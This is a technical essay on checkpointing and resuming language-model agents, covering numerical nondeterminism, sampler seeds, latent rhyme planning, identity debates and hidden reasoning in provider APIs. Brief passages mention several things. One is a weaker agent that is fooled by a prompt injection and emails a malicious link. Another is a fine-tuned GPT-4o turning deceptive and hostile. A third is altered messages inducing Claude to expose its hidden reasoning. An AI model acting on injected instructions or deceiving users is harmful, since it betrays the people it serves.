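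This is a strict test, since a mismatch in the last digit of one score counts as a failure even if the most probable token is the same. Its results are therefore compatible with the deletion experiment of Qasim and colleagues, in which six models produced the same 30 tokens with and without a cache. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) generated up to 128 tokens on mathematics problems using FP16, a 16-bit number format, and found that every pair of runs differed somewhere, even with greedy decoding. When they switched to the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, no tokens differed, which supports rounding as the cause. But their rate of 100% is unusually high. The runs with a cache were also more accurate in eight of nine conditions, and it isn't obvious why rounding would favor them. The exact figures may depend on the software they used.

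### How rounding changes long chains of reasoning

A tiny difference in the logits matters if two tokens are almost equally likely, and a long chain of reasoning contains many such points. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones on mathematics and programming. NeurIPS accepted the paper under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The researchers used greedy decoding and ran all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

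DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, varied the most. Most servers use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. With BF16, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, which is fewer than three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, and a difference of thousands of tokens means that the model reasoned along different lines. On MATH500, a larger test, over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32, the 32-bit format.

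At one point where two runs in the study diverged, the model in one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other run, "have" was ahead of "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that token the two runs had different contexts, so even a perfectly deterministic computer would have continued them differently.

### What it costs to fix the order

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for a given token in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for all batch sizes. For attention, it fixed the size of the parts each sum is split into, whereas ordinary kernels set the number of parts. A sum over 1,000 keys is then always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, while an ordinary kernel might use four parts of 250 in one batch and a different split in the next. The new kernels also put new keys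 into the cache before attention starts, so the boundary between cached and new tokens no longer affects how the sum is split. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The new kernels were also slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that the developers of SGLang, another server program, had cut the average slowdown to about 34%. The slowdown can also affect users who don't need repeatable results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed them forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the batch's throughput by 56%. The paper's method generates tokens with the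 fast kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order, and goes back if they don't match.

Newer methods have reduced the cost a great deal:

- The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its own batch-invariant kernels for training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts their overhead for generating text at a negligible level.
- *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) leave the fast kernels alone and keep the shape of the batch fixed, for example by padding it. BlockLock added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in tests with four requests at a time, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.
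- Xin and colleagues fix only the settings that decide which fast kernel runs. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. The highest ratios come from overloaded servers.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee that a rebuilt cache is exact. In tests by Qin and colleagues, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched at all 384 positions with Llama 3.1 8B, but at 5 or 192 positions with Gemma 3 4B, depending on the attention kernel. One reason is that Gemma's sliding windows make the software choose different kernels in different situations. Qin and colleagues built their own server program and proved, under stated assumptions about the compiler and the GPU, that batching, caching and recomputation can't change its logits. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models.

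More precise arithmetic, such as FP32, is an alternative to fixing the order. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so they propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Answers can still diverge with this method, but fewer than 3.4% did.

### One sampling step with a random number

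At temperatures above zero, the sampler adds randomness by design. Suppose again that the agent has just edited the price page and can either start the test server or run the automatic tests, and that the first tokens of these two commands have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and picks the first token of the server command if u is below 0.60, so the agent starts the server if u is 0.31 and runs the tests if u is 0.85.

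Suppose someone replays this step with the same u, but rounding has lowered the first probability to 0.599. Draws of 0.31 and 0.85 still give the same tokens. The choice changes only if u lies between 0.599 and 0.600, which happens once in 1,000 draws. With two tokens, the chance that the replay picks the other one equals the drift in probability. Greedy decoding would pick the first token in both cases, since a drift of 0.001 can't reverse a lead of 0.20.

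Small chances add up over a long run. If each token has a chance δ of changing, independently of the others, the chance that n tokens all stay the same is

(1 − δ)ⁿ

For δ = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is about 0.37, so a replay with the correct random numbers would still diverge in about 63% of cases. An agent that works for hours generates far more than 1,000 tokens.

vLLM and most other modern server programs sample in a slightly different way, called the Gumbel-Max trick. The sampler draws a random number gᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, from a bell-like distribution with a long upper tail, and picks the token with the largest value of

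ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The token probabilities are the same as with a single u. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used this method to check text from one server on another with the same random numbers, and over 98% of the tokens matched. The second server read the original text at each step, so one mismatch didn't affect later tokens. In a free-running replay it would. If 2% of tokens changed independently, only about 13% of replays would get through 100 tokens without diverging.

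### What exact replay requires

A random number generator on a computer is a deterministic program. It starts from a number called the seed and produces a fixed sequence. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, every sampled token uses up the next draw, so the same prompt can give a different token a moment later. To continue a run exactly, an operator has to save the following along with the tokens:

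- the seed and the type of generator;
- the generator's position in its sequence;
- the sampler settings, such as the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens;
- the weights and the number format;
- the versions of the server program and its libraries, including the choice of kernels;
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model is divided among them.

The operator also needs kernels whose results don't depend on the batch or the state of the cache. Otherwise, the list would have to include other users' requests too.

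A snapshot can easily omit the random number generator's position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of a test environment in which tools fail at random. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions. They restored 24 snapshots with the right seed but without the position. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. Five copies of the same snapshot always agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Saving the position removed every divergence. The final grade was the same in all cases, but the script retried failed tools, which a real agent might not do.

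Some samplers make the position easy to recover. SGLang's deterministic mode computes the noise from a seed with a fixed formula, so the noise doesn't depend on how many draws other requests have used. But Xin and colleagues found that the mode's seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

Software versions matter because a single library can make results vary despite other precautions. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a server on which repeating a computation in the same process gave identical bits at only 30% of positions. The cause was the attention kernel in one version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. With that kernel disabled, all positions matched. This is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a model gives the same result whenever it gets the same batch. Hardware differences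 are harder to overcome, since neither Qin and colleagues nor Xin and colleagues promise identical bits on a different type of GPU.

### Whether lost randomness is lost progress

Most saved agents come with none of this, which raises the question of whether they have lost any of their work. There is a good argument that they haven't. The past draws affected the run only by choosing tokens, and those tokens are in the context. The future draws haven't chosen anything yet, and any fresh random numbers are as good as the ones the generator would have produced. If uᵢ is the draw that chose token i, then

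P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, … | x₁, …, xₜ, u₁, …, uₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, … | x₁, …, xₜ)

Once the tokens are known, the draws behind them say nothing more about what comes next.

Restarting an agent with fresh random numbers can change whether it succeeds, but not its chance of success. The generator's seed had already fixed its future draws, and those draws might have led the agent to a correct answer where the restored agent fails. But the lost draws had nothing to do with the quality of the agent's work. If a thousand agents, each with a 30% chance of success from its present context, crash and restart with fresh numbers, some that would have succeeded will fail and about as many that would have failed will succeed, so about 300 succeed either way.

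The argument requires all the past tokens, including those of an unfinished reply. DeepSeek's engineers had to deal with unfinished replies when other jobs interrupted their models during training. Suppose a model gives a short answer half the time and a long one the other half, and an interruption comes when only the long ones are unfinished. If the server throws these away and starts again, half of the new attempts will be short, so 75% of the final answers will be short instead of 50%. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a log to which the server adds each token as soon as the model generates it. A resumed model continues from the partial reply, so the mix stays the same. Starting again with the same seed would also be correct if the kernels were deterministic, but the server would have to generate the lost tokens again.

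The new draws must also be independent of the old ones. Suppose two steps in a row give 0.60 to token A and 0.40 to token B. The sampler picks A at the first step, so the random number u was below 0.60, and then the server crashes. If the restored sampler starts again from the original seed, it draws the same u for the second step, and A is certain when it should have a probability of 60%. *Break Step* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, points out more generally that requests sharing a seed can each be valid samples without being independent of one another. Restoring the seed without the position can therefore be worse than restoring neither, so an operator who can't recover the position should choose a new seed.

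If a sampler had its own memory, a random draw could decide something that isn't in the context yet. For example, the sampler could flip a coin at the start to choose between a formal and a casual tone, then look up the result at every token. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that the correct next-token probabilities can still be recovered from the visible text by estimating how likely each hidden state is, given the text so far. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible states. A restored sampler could then continue with the correct probabilities, but it might choose the casual tone where the original had chosen the formal one. Ordinary samplers have no such memory apart from the random number generator.

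A restored agent with all the tokens and fresh, independent draws meets the statistical standard, apart from the drift due to rounding. The drift is a weak objection if the hardware and software are the same, because the uninterrupted agent's probabilities would also have depended on the load. Some evidence suggests that drift has little effect on average results even across configurations. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 random runs per AIME problem, the standard deviation of accuracy across six configurations was less than 0.9 points for every model. It was 0.37 points for the model that had varied by 9.15 points with greedy decoding. Chance alone could produce differences of this size. The agent also meets the task standard on average, as far as the sampler is concerned, but it fails the exact standard.

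### When someone needs the same run again

That failure matters to a developer looking for a rare fault. Suppose an agent deletes the price page in one run out of 1,000. The saved text shows what the agent did, and a prefill shows roughly how probable each token was. But reproducing the fault from the start would take about 1,000 attempts on average with fresh random draws, and only one with the original draws and deterministic kernels.

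Customers who pay a company to run a model may want to check that it used that model with the promised settings. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. In the example with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, both tokens are plausible, so an auditor can't object to either from the text alone. If the auditor also knows that u was 0.31, they can tell that the second token was wrong.

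*DiFR* uses this idea and allows for rounding by measuring how far each token falls short of the one the auditor's own sampler would have picked. With the seed, the sampler settings and the model specification, the method almost always detected within 300 tokens that a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Without the seed, an auditor can still measure how probable the tokens are on average, but this takes roughly five to ten times as much text for some faults, and a dishonest provider can hide the compression by adjusting the temperature.

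Exact replay is now practical for someone who controls the server. Xin and colleagues generated 512 random answers with each of three models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Every answer replayed bit for bit even when the batches and the split between cached and new tokens changed, at 84% to 92% of standard throughput. Someone who reaches a model through a company's interface usually can't choose its kernels or hardware, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may not be available there. They recommend running the restored agent many times and comparing the results with repeated runs of the original.

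## Moving a half-written couplet to another server or another model

Losing an agent's future random draws loses no work, but losing a plan that the model has formed and not written down would be more serious. The standard example is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and its activations already represent the word "rabbit" before it writes "His". If the server crashes after "His hunger", the saved text does not contain the word "rabbit". *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses this example in a debate about what counts as one continuing mind. The example is also a good test of whether text alone can preserve an unwritten plan.

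### How researchers found the plan

A model could write the second line in two ways, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation and planning. In improvisation, the model picks each word as it comes and looks for a rhyme at the end, while in planning it chooses the rhyme first and writes towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Haiku to improvise. To check, they built a more readable approximation of the model by replacing the neurons of its feed-forward networks with 30 million features, units that often respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a rhyme. They then traced back from the output "rabbit" to find which features had contributed to it.

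Several important features were active on the newline token between the two lines. The end of "grab it" activated features for its sound, and these activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

Since the approximation is imperfect, the researchers tested this hypothesis by changing the activations of Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the line ended in "habit" instead. The earlier words in the line changed too, so the plan had also influenced those. They then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, which affected the ending only at the newline. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's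 verdant green", which ends in the injected word even though it doesn't rhyme with "light".

These are strong tests of cause and effect, but they don't measure how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either Haiku wrote without a plan or their tools failed to detect it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling something a plan. It must cause the model to produce a certain word or concept later, and it must shape the words in between so that they lead to that word or concept. The rabbit features meet both conditions. If a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" and already represents "Austin" when it processes "Texas", that representation meets only the first condition, because the model would write "is" whatever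 the capital was.

Other models often rhyme without a plan of this kind. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied the activations at the newline from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then followed the copied rhyme in up to 63% of samples. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, because it rests on five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same swap had almost no effect at any layer. A simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from their activations at the newline, but the models didn't use that information and relied throughout on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports the same contrast between two smaller models. Steering at the newline can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often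 identify a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom plan far ahead.

### The same model on a second server

A pause by itself does not affect the couplet. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a language model does no computing between one token and the next, so a pause has no train of thought to interrupt. The couplet's continuation depends on whether the next step has access to the same activations.

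Once the model has written "His hunger", the plan is in the keys and values the server cached for the newline. The rabbit features are active only at the newline, and later tokens get the information through attention. If the operator copies the whole cache to a second server, the plan is copied too, and the next step uses the same numbers it would have used on the first server.

More often, as Beckmann and Butlin note, the second server rebuilds the cache from the text by prefill, and this restores even a plan that was never written down. The activations at the newline depend only on the text up to that point, so the second server computes the rabbit features there just as the first did, and "His hunger", which comes later, doesn't affect them. Prefill also runs the same attention heads on the same words. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that five heads carry rhyme information from the last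 word of the first line to the newline, and that these heads account for about 90% of the effect of swapping all the activations there.

The plan also doesn't depend on the sampler, because the model computes it before the sampler picks the first word of the new line. With fresh random numbers the line may still end in "habit", which was a candidate from the start, but that was just as likely without the crash.

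The remaining difference is rounding, which Beckmann and Butlin think is plausibly too small to change what a feature like "rabbit" represents. They don't measure this, and if two rhymes were almost equally likely, rounding might change which one the model picks. Anyone could test this on an open model such as Gemma-3-27B by deleting the cache in the middle of the second line, rebuilding it, and comparing the activations at the newline before and after.

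### Whether a rebuilt plan is the old plan

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), argues that chatbots create an illusion of one companion present throughout a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) quote the central passage in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. One step of a conversation might run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and usually no single copy of the model handles all of it. According to Birch, the steps are linked by a textual record and by copies of the model that have similar weights. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Good notes help the new doctor continue the treatment without making her the same person as the old one.

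The couplet supports this argument more strongly than the notes do. Suppose a person had typed the first line and "His hunger", and no model had ever worked on the poem. A prefill of that text would produce exactly the same rabbit features. So when a second server takes over Haiku's couplet, the first server's plan affects the new plan only by having helped to select the words "His hunger". A defender of Birch can say that the second server has worked out what plan would fit the text, as a well-informed new doctor would, and that nothing of the old plan has survived.

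Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks what happens inside the model. When Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens and works on token 101, its attention layers can draw on

8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000

separate links to the past, each of which carries 128 numbers. They call these links attention streams. Some of what the streams carry resembles a mental state. The rabbit features form before the action, guide it while it is under way, and bring about the outcome they represent, which is much of what philosophers expect of an intention. On this view, the steps of a conversation have far more in common than a set of notes could record.

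The count of 64,000 is weaker evidence of something like an intention than the rabbit result is, because it follows from the size of the model and the length of the text and would be the same for 100 random words. Llama-3.1-70B, a later version of the model in the example, has just as many streams, but Ma and Rui found that it made almost no use of a plan at the newline. The evidence has to come from experiments on what the streams carry, and those results differ between models.

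Still, both sides are right about the amount of information. The 64,000 streams carry about 8.2 million numbers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it takes 17 bits to specify one of them and at most 1,700 bits, or about 210 bytes, to specify all 100. So the streams are far richer than the transcript, but the transcript still determines them. If C is the cache, θ the weights and x the tokens, then with ideal arithmetic

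H(C | θ, x) = 0

where H is the uncertainty that remains about C for someone who has θ and x. A chess game is similar. A list of the moves takes up far less space than a diagram of every position with notes on which pieces are under attack, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the diagrams and the notes from the list. For a language model, the weights take the place of the rules.

The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes and answers another of Birch's arguments, that the activations at one step leave those at the next largely undetermined because the sampler picks the next token at random. The post compares this with a person who lists five things to do, gives each a probability, and then does whatever a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk, nobody would say that a different person took it. A more direct reply is that the sampler decides only which token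 comes next, and the model's activations for earlier tokens stay as they were. Whatever word follows "His hunger", the keys and values at the newline are unchanged.

There is still dispute over whether a state that a server recomputes is the same state continuing. Beckmann and Butlin describe two readings of the move by prefill. Each server may host a new individual, which begins by going through its predecessor's history, or there may be one individual whose inner states are interrupted and then reconstructed. They favor neither very strongly, though they think copying the cache would avoid the problem. Keeling and Street come closer to the second reading. They would presumably count the new doctor as psychologically continuous with the old one if she were his exact duplicate, with the same memories and dispositions. Two running copies of one model are duplicates in this sense.

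Whether a rebuilt plan is good enough depends on what one thinks makes a person the same over time. Measuring activations can't settle this, since both sides can accept that the activations match. The forum post refers to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is a chain of memories, intentions and character traits, whatever causes the links. On that view, a rebuilt plan can be good enough. Someone who requires the same physical process to continue will reject it, and should probably reject the copied cache too, because it also ends up on different hardware. An operator can leave the question open, because the rebuilt plan has the same effect on the rest of the line, apart from rounding.

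### A different model takes over

If the second server runs a different model, that model has to process the text with its own weights, because only Haiku's attention heads can make proper use of the old cache. Beckmann and Butlin imagine that the new model might continue with "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit".

The new model may not have a plan to replace the old model's plan. If Gemma-3-27B starts the second line and Llama-3.1-70B finishes it, the results of Ma and Rui suggest that Llama will use the last word of the first line rather than any rhyme information it has at the newline. It can still rhyme, because that word is in the text. The new run fails the exact and statistical standards, since another model has different probabilities. Whether it meets the task standard depends on how good the new model is. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 first lines, and the larger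 ones rhymed more than half the time while the smaller ones failed.

The words that gave rise to a couplet's plan are still in the context for any competent model to use, but an agent's unwritten state can be harder to replace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, describes a way to find words that a model is disposed to say but hasn't said. For each word in the vocabulary, the method identifies a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the method picked out "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer. In another case, the model had received suspicious search results, and its activations represented them as a prompt injection, a text planted to make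 an agent follow someone else's instructions.

Suppose the agent in the price-page job reads such a text and the server crashes before it has written anything about it. If the same model resumes the job, a prefill recreates the warning. A weaker model might read the same text, fail to recognize the trick, and email the colleague a malicious link. In a planned handover between models, it would therefore help if the first model wrote down its assessment of what it has read as well as the next steps. That would turn into text only the part of the unwritten state that the model can and does report.

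### Whether the conversation continues

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks a conversation can continue after it moves to another server or model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory. He defines a thread as a series of running model instances, each of which receives the previous one's conversation history as its own context (quoted in the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025). The definition doesn't require the instances to have the same weights. Chalmers compares the result to a shopping cart on a website, which is real and lasting even though many machines maintain it in turn.

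Keeling and Street also allow for continuity across models, for a different reason. They locate the character in the exchange between the user and the model, since each keeps predicting what the other will do. On their view, the character has a mind if ascribing beliefs and aims to it helps us predict the exchange much better, and several models can sustain that mind in turn. Beckmann and Butlin instead conclude that the conversation has hosted two minds in succession, because a change of model replaces all the internal states at once, for reasons unrelated to their content.

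These views concern different things. A thread can survive the loss of every plan in the cache, because it requires only that the next model receive the history. Coherent text doesn't show that the plans survived. The blog post suggests alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and its author expects the result to make sense. That seems likely, since each model would read everything the other had written. But each would compute its own internal states from that text, and the two might be planning different rhymes.

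### The weights that a saved context needs

A saved context records the model's state only when combined with the weights that will process it, and the text does not show whether those weights have changed.

Some products routinely switch between models. The blog post gives the example of GPT-5, where a router may send each message to a different internal model depending on the prompt. To restore such a system, the operator needs the current model and the rule that will choose the next one. If that rule depends on server load, the probabilities after a restart do too. The operator doesn't need to repeat the earlier switches, because the earlier models affect the present only through the tokens they wrote.

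Mixture-of-experts models also contain a router, but it causes fewer problems. It sends each token through only some of the feed-forward networks, which Birch and the blog post both treat as a change in what processes the conversation. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that the attention layers are the same for every token. The router's weights are also fixed, so the same text normally takes the same route again, unless rounding changes a close choice between networks.

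When a provider retires a model and keeps its weights private, a customer who saved every token can no longer restore the model's original state or compute what it would have done next. A successor model can still use the transcript, as a human colleague could. If the weights are open, the customer can avoid this loss by keeping a copy of them.

Updates can have the same effect without anyone noticing, because providers may release several versions of a model under one name. The blog post mentions an especially sycophantic version of GPT-4o from early 2025. A checkpoint that records only "GPT-4o" doesn't specify whether to restore that version or another. The operator should save an exact version number where the provider offers one. Saving the probabilities of some tokens also helps, because the operator can run the same text through the restored model and compare its probabilities with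 the saved ones. Differences much larger than rounding error suggest that the weights or settings have changed.

One might hope that a small update makes little difference. Keeling and Street leave open whether two models with slightly different weights could be similar enough for psychological continuity, for example a large model and a smaller one that learned to imitate it. But a small change in training can have broad effects. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then also gave deceptive and hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Later studies traced such changes to directions in the activations that represent character traits. In the simplest case, fine-tuning amounts to adding a constant vector

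b = α · v

to the activations, where v is the direction for the trait and α is the strength. This small addition can affect the model's behavior in almost any context. An agent that resumes its work after an update of this kind would have all its notes and might still act quite differently.

### Weights that change during the work

Some designs drop the assumption of frozen weights altogether. In test-time training, the model keeps learning from the text while it processes it. A simple version updates the weights after each piece of text:

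θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ; xₜ)

Here L measures the model's error in predicting the latest piece xₜ, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the step size. Continual learning is the broader idea that a model keeps learning from its work over weeks or months.

In the simplest case, the server can still rebuild the full working state from the text. If the operator has the original weights θ₀, the complete text and the update rule, and the updates involve no randomness, the server can process the text again and repeat every update. It has to divide the text at the same points as before, because each update changes the weights that process the next piece. This takes more computation than an ordinary prefill, since computing the updates requires extra passes through the model. Rounding errors in early updates also carry over into later ones.

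Saving the final weights avoids repeating the updates, but it may not be enough for an exact restore. Suppose the model read the first line of the couplet with weights θ₁, updated them to θ₂, and then wrote "His hunger". If the server kept its cache through the update, the keys and values for the first line came from θ₁. A prefill with θ₂ would compute different ones, which might change the plan at the newline. The cache then can't be rebuilt from the text and final weights alone, so an exact restore would require saving the cache too or replaying the whole process.

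The updates need not take much space. Gemma 3 4B uses vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a square weight matrix of that width contains about 6.6 million. A common way to save space is to leave the matrix alone and learn a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. With a thickness of 8, the correction has

2 × 8 × 2,560 = 40,960

numbers, or about 0.6% of the full matrix. An operator could save many versions of it over a long job.

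Saving the text alone isn't enough when the weight updates depend on something that isn't in the agent's context. The system might learn from users' ratings, a random selection of past examples, or other agents' work. It might also discard old text after learning from it. Suppose the agent in the price-page job learns that the colleague wants short emails, and the system stores this lesson in the weights but deletes the conversation it came from. An agent restored from the original weights and the remaining text would have lost that lesson.

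If an operator restores Monday's files and conversation but keeps Friday's weights, the agent may act on lessons from work that isn't in its context. But if many agents share the same changing weights, restoring Monday's weights for one agent would also erase what the others have learned since.

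## Continuing a session whose reasoning the provider keeps hidden

A developer who runs an open model can save every token it conditions on. Most developers instead use an API to send requests to a model on a provider's servers, and the provider hides some of the tokens. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, argues that a list of messages is therefore the wrong way to think about such a conversation. The developer and the provider each hold part of the state, some of the provider's part is hidden, and the usual APIs offer few ways to keep the two parts synchronized.

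### One session, as saved and as processed

Suppose the price-page job runs on Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models. The harness sends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and the model reasons before acting. It notices that the shop's invoice template also contains the old tax rate. Because the user asked only about the price page, it decides to leave the template alone and mention it in the email to the colleague. Then it requests the edit.

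The harness receives the edit command and a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the block's text field is empty by default on this model, and the signature field contains the full reasoning, encrypted. The developer can save the block but can't read the plan about the invoice template.

| Part of the session | What the developer can save | What the model conditions on |
|---|---|---|
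| Instructions and request | The text the harness sent | That text, with markers for who wrote what and anything the provider adds |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and parameters as structured data | The provider's own way of writing them out as tokens |
| Settings, such as how much effort to spend | The value in the request | With Anthropic's models, tokens that express the setting |
| Reasoning before the edit | An encrypted block, and a summary if the developer asks for one | The full reasoning |
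| The edit command and its result | Both in full | Both in full, with formatting tokens |
| A web search that the provider runs to confirm the tax rate | Often only an encrypted block or a list of sources | The results as the provider inserted them |

The model receives one stream of tokens, in which special tokens and formatting separate the user's words from its own. Ronacher points out that anyone running an open-weight model can send it token sequences directly, while a commercial provider inserts the markers and tool definitions where developers can't see them. OpenAI also has developers label each of the model's messages as commentary or a final answer. If a developer saves the text without these labels, GPT-5.5 may later treat an old progress update as a final answer and stop early.

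A developer can get some of the missing text, but only by asking for it when making the request. OpenAI lists file search results, web search sources and the output of code run on its servers as optional parts of a response. But when OpenAI's server compacts a long history, it returns the result as an item with encrypted content, according to OpenAI's reference. The developer can still read the old messages, but not the shorter version that replaced them in the context.

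The summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute for the reasoning, because a different model writes it and the model doing the work never receives it. If the developer pastes text into the empty field of a thinking block, Anthropic's server ignores the text and uses the signature. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted original.

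Providers hide the reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on their model's outputs. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that encrypting the reasoning wasn't enough, because someone who altered the earlier messages could induce Claude to write it out in readable form. Many of the rules that complicate saving a session exist to stop this.

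### How the reasoning gets back to the model

After the edit, the harness resends the whole conversation with its result at the end. The harness has to include the thinking block unchanged. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt, so the model again conditions on its plan to mention the invoice template.

OpenAI uses a similar method when the developer tells it not to store responses. The output then includes encrypted reasoning items, which the developer returns in their original order. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the signatures as encrypted "representations of the model's internal thought process", which could be the reasoning text or something else. A signature comes with the first tool call in each step, and the developer must return it in the same place.

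Sending everything each time adds up. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000

tokens in total. OpenAI also offers to keep the history on its own servers. The developer sends the identifier of the previous response together with the new message, and the server supplies the rest. This saves sending the text, though the model still conditions on all of it and OpenAI still charges for it.

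An identifier is easy to save, but it only points to data the provider stores. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, while its conversation objects have no such limit. Even within the 30 days, a developer who resumes with the identifier alone would get the agent's history without its top-level instructions, because those apply only to the request that contains them.

OpenAI advises developers using its persistent-connection mode to start a new chain and send the full context if the server can't resolve an identifier, which is possible only if they saved that context. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user tried to export the encrypted reasoning from a stored response, but according to the error message, this wasn't possible for persisted responses. The user complained that this made it impossible to continue a conversation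 properly after 30 days. They could still send the visible messages in a new chain, but without the reasoning behind them.

Ronacher also worries that the server and the developer's program may disagree about what has happened in a session. If the network fails just after the server records a step, the program may not know that the step happened. Ronacher has seen sessions with stored state get stuck with no way to recover them. He recommends borrowing from "local-first" software, whose developers have worked for a decade on programs that go offline and later merge their changes. Such software separates the authoritative record from data that can be derived from it. For an agent, the conversation history would be the authoritative record, and the KV cache would be derived from it.

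### When a saved block no longer works

Reasoning that the developer didn't save isn't always a loss, because some models discard it anyway. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the API removes all earlier thinking when the user sends a new message, so even an uninterrupted agent would lose it then. Newer Claude models keep the thinking from all earlier turns, where a turn is everything from a user's message to the finished answer. Similarly, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 use only the current turn's reasoning by default, while GPT-5.6 models also use reasoning from earlier turns. Whether a readable transcript is missing anything therefore depends on the model, the settings and when the session was saved.

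Within a turn that uses tools, the client has to send the reasoning back to the provider. For Gemini 3 models, Google's API rejects a request if the current turn is missing a required signature. A signature missing from an earlier turn causes no error, "though performance may degrade". Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* likewise warns that dropping blocks can lose their reasoning without an error. Saving only blocks of the type "thinking" is an easy mistake, because it discards the safety-redacted reasoning that Anthropic sometimes returns as a separate type.

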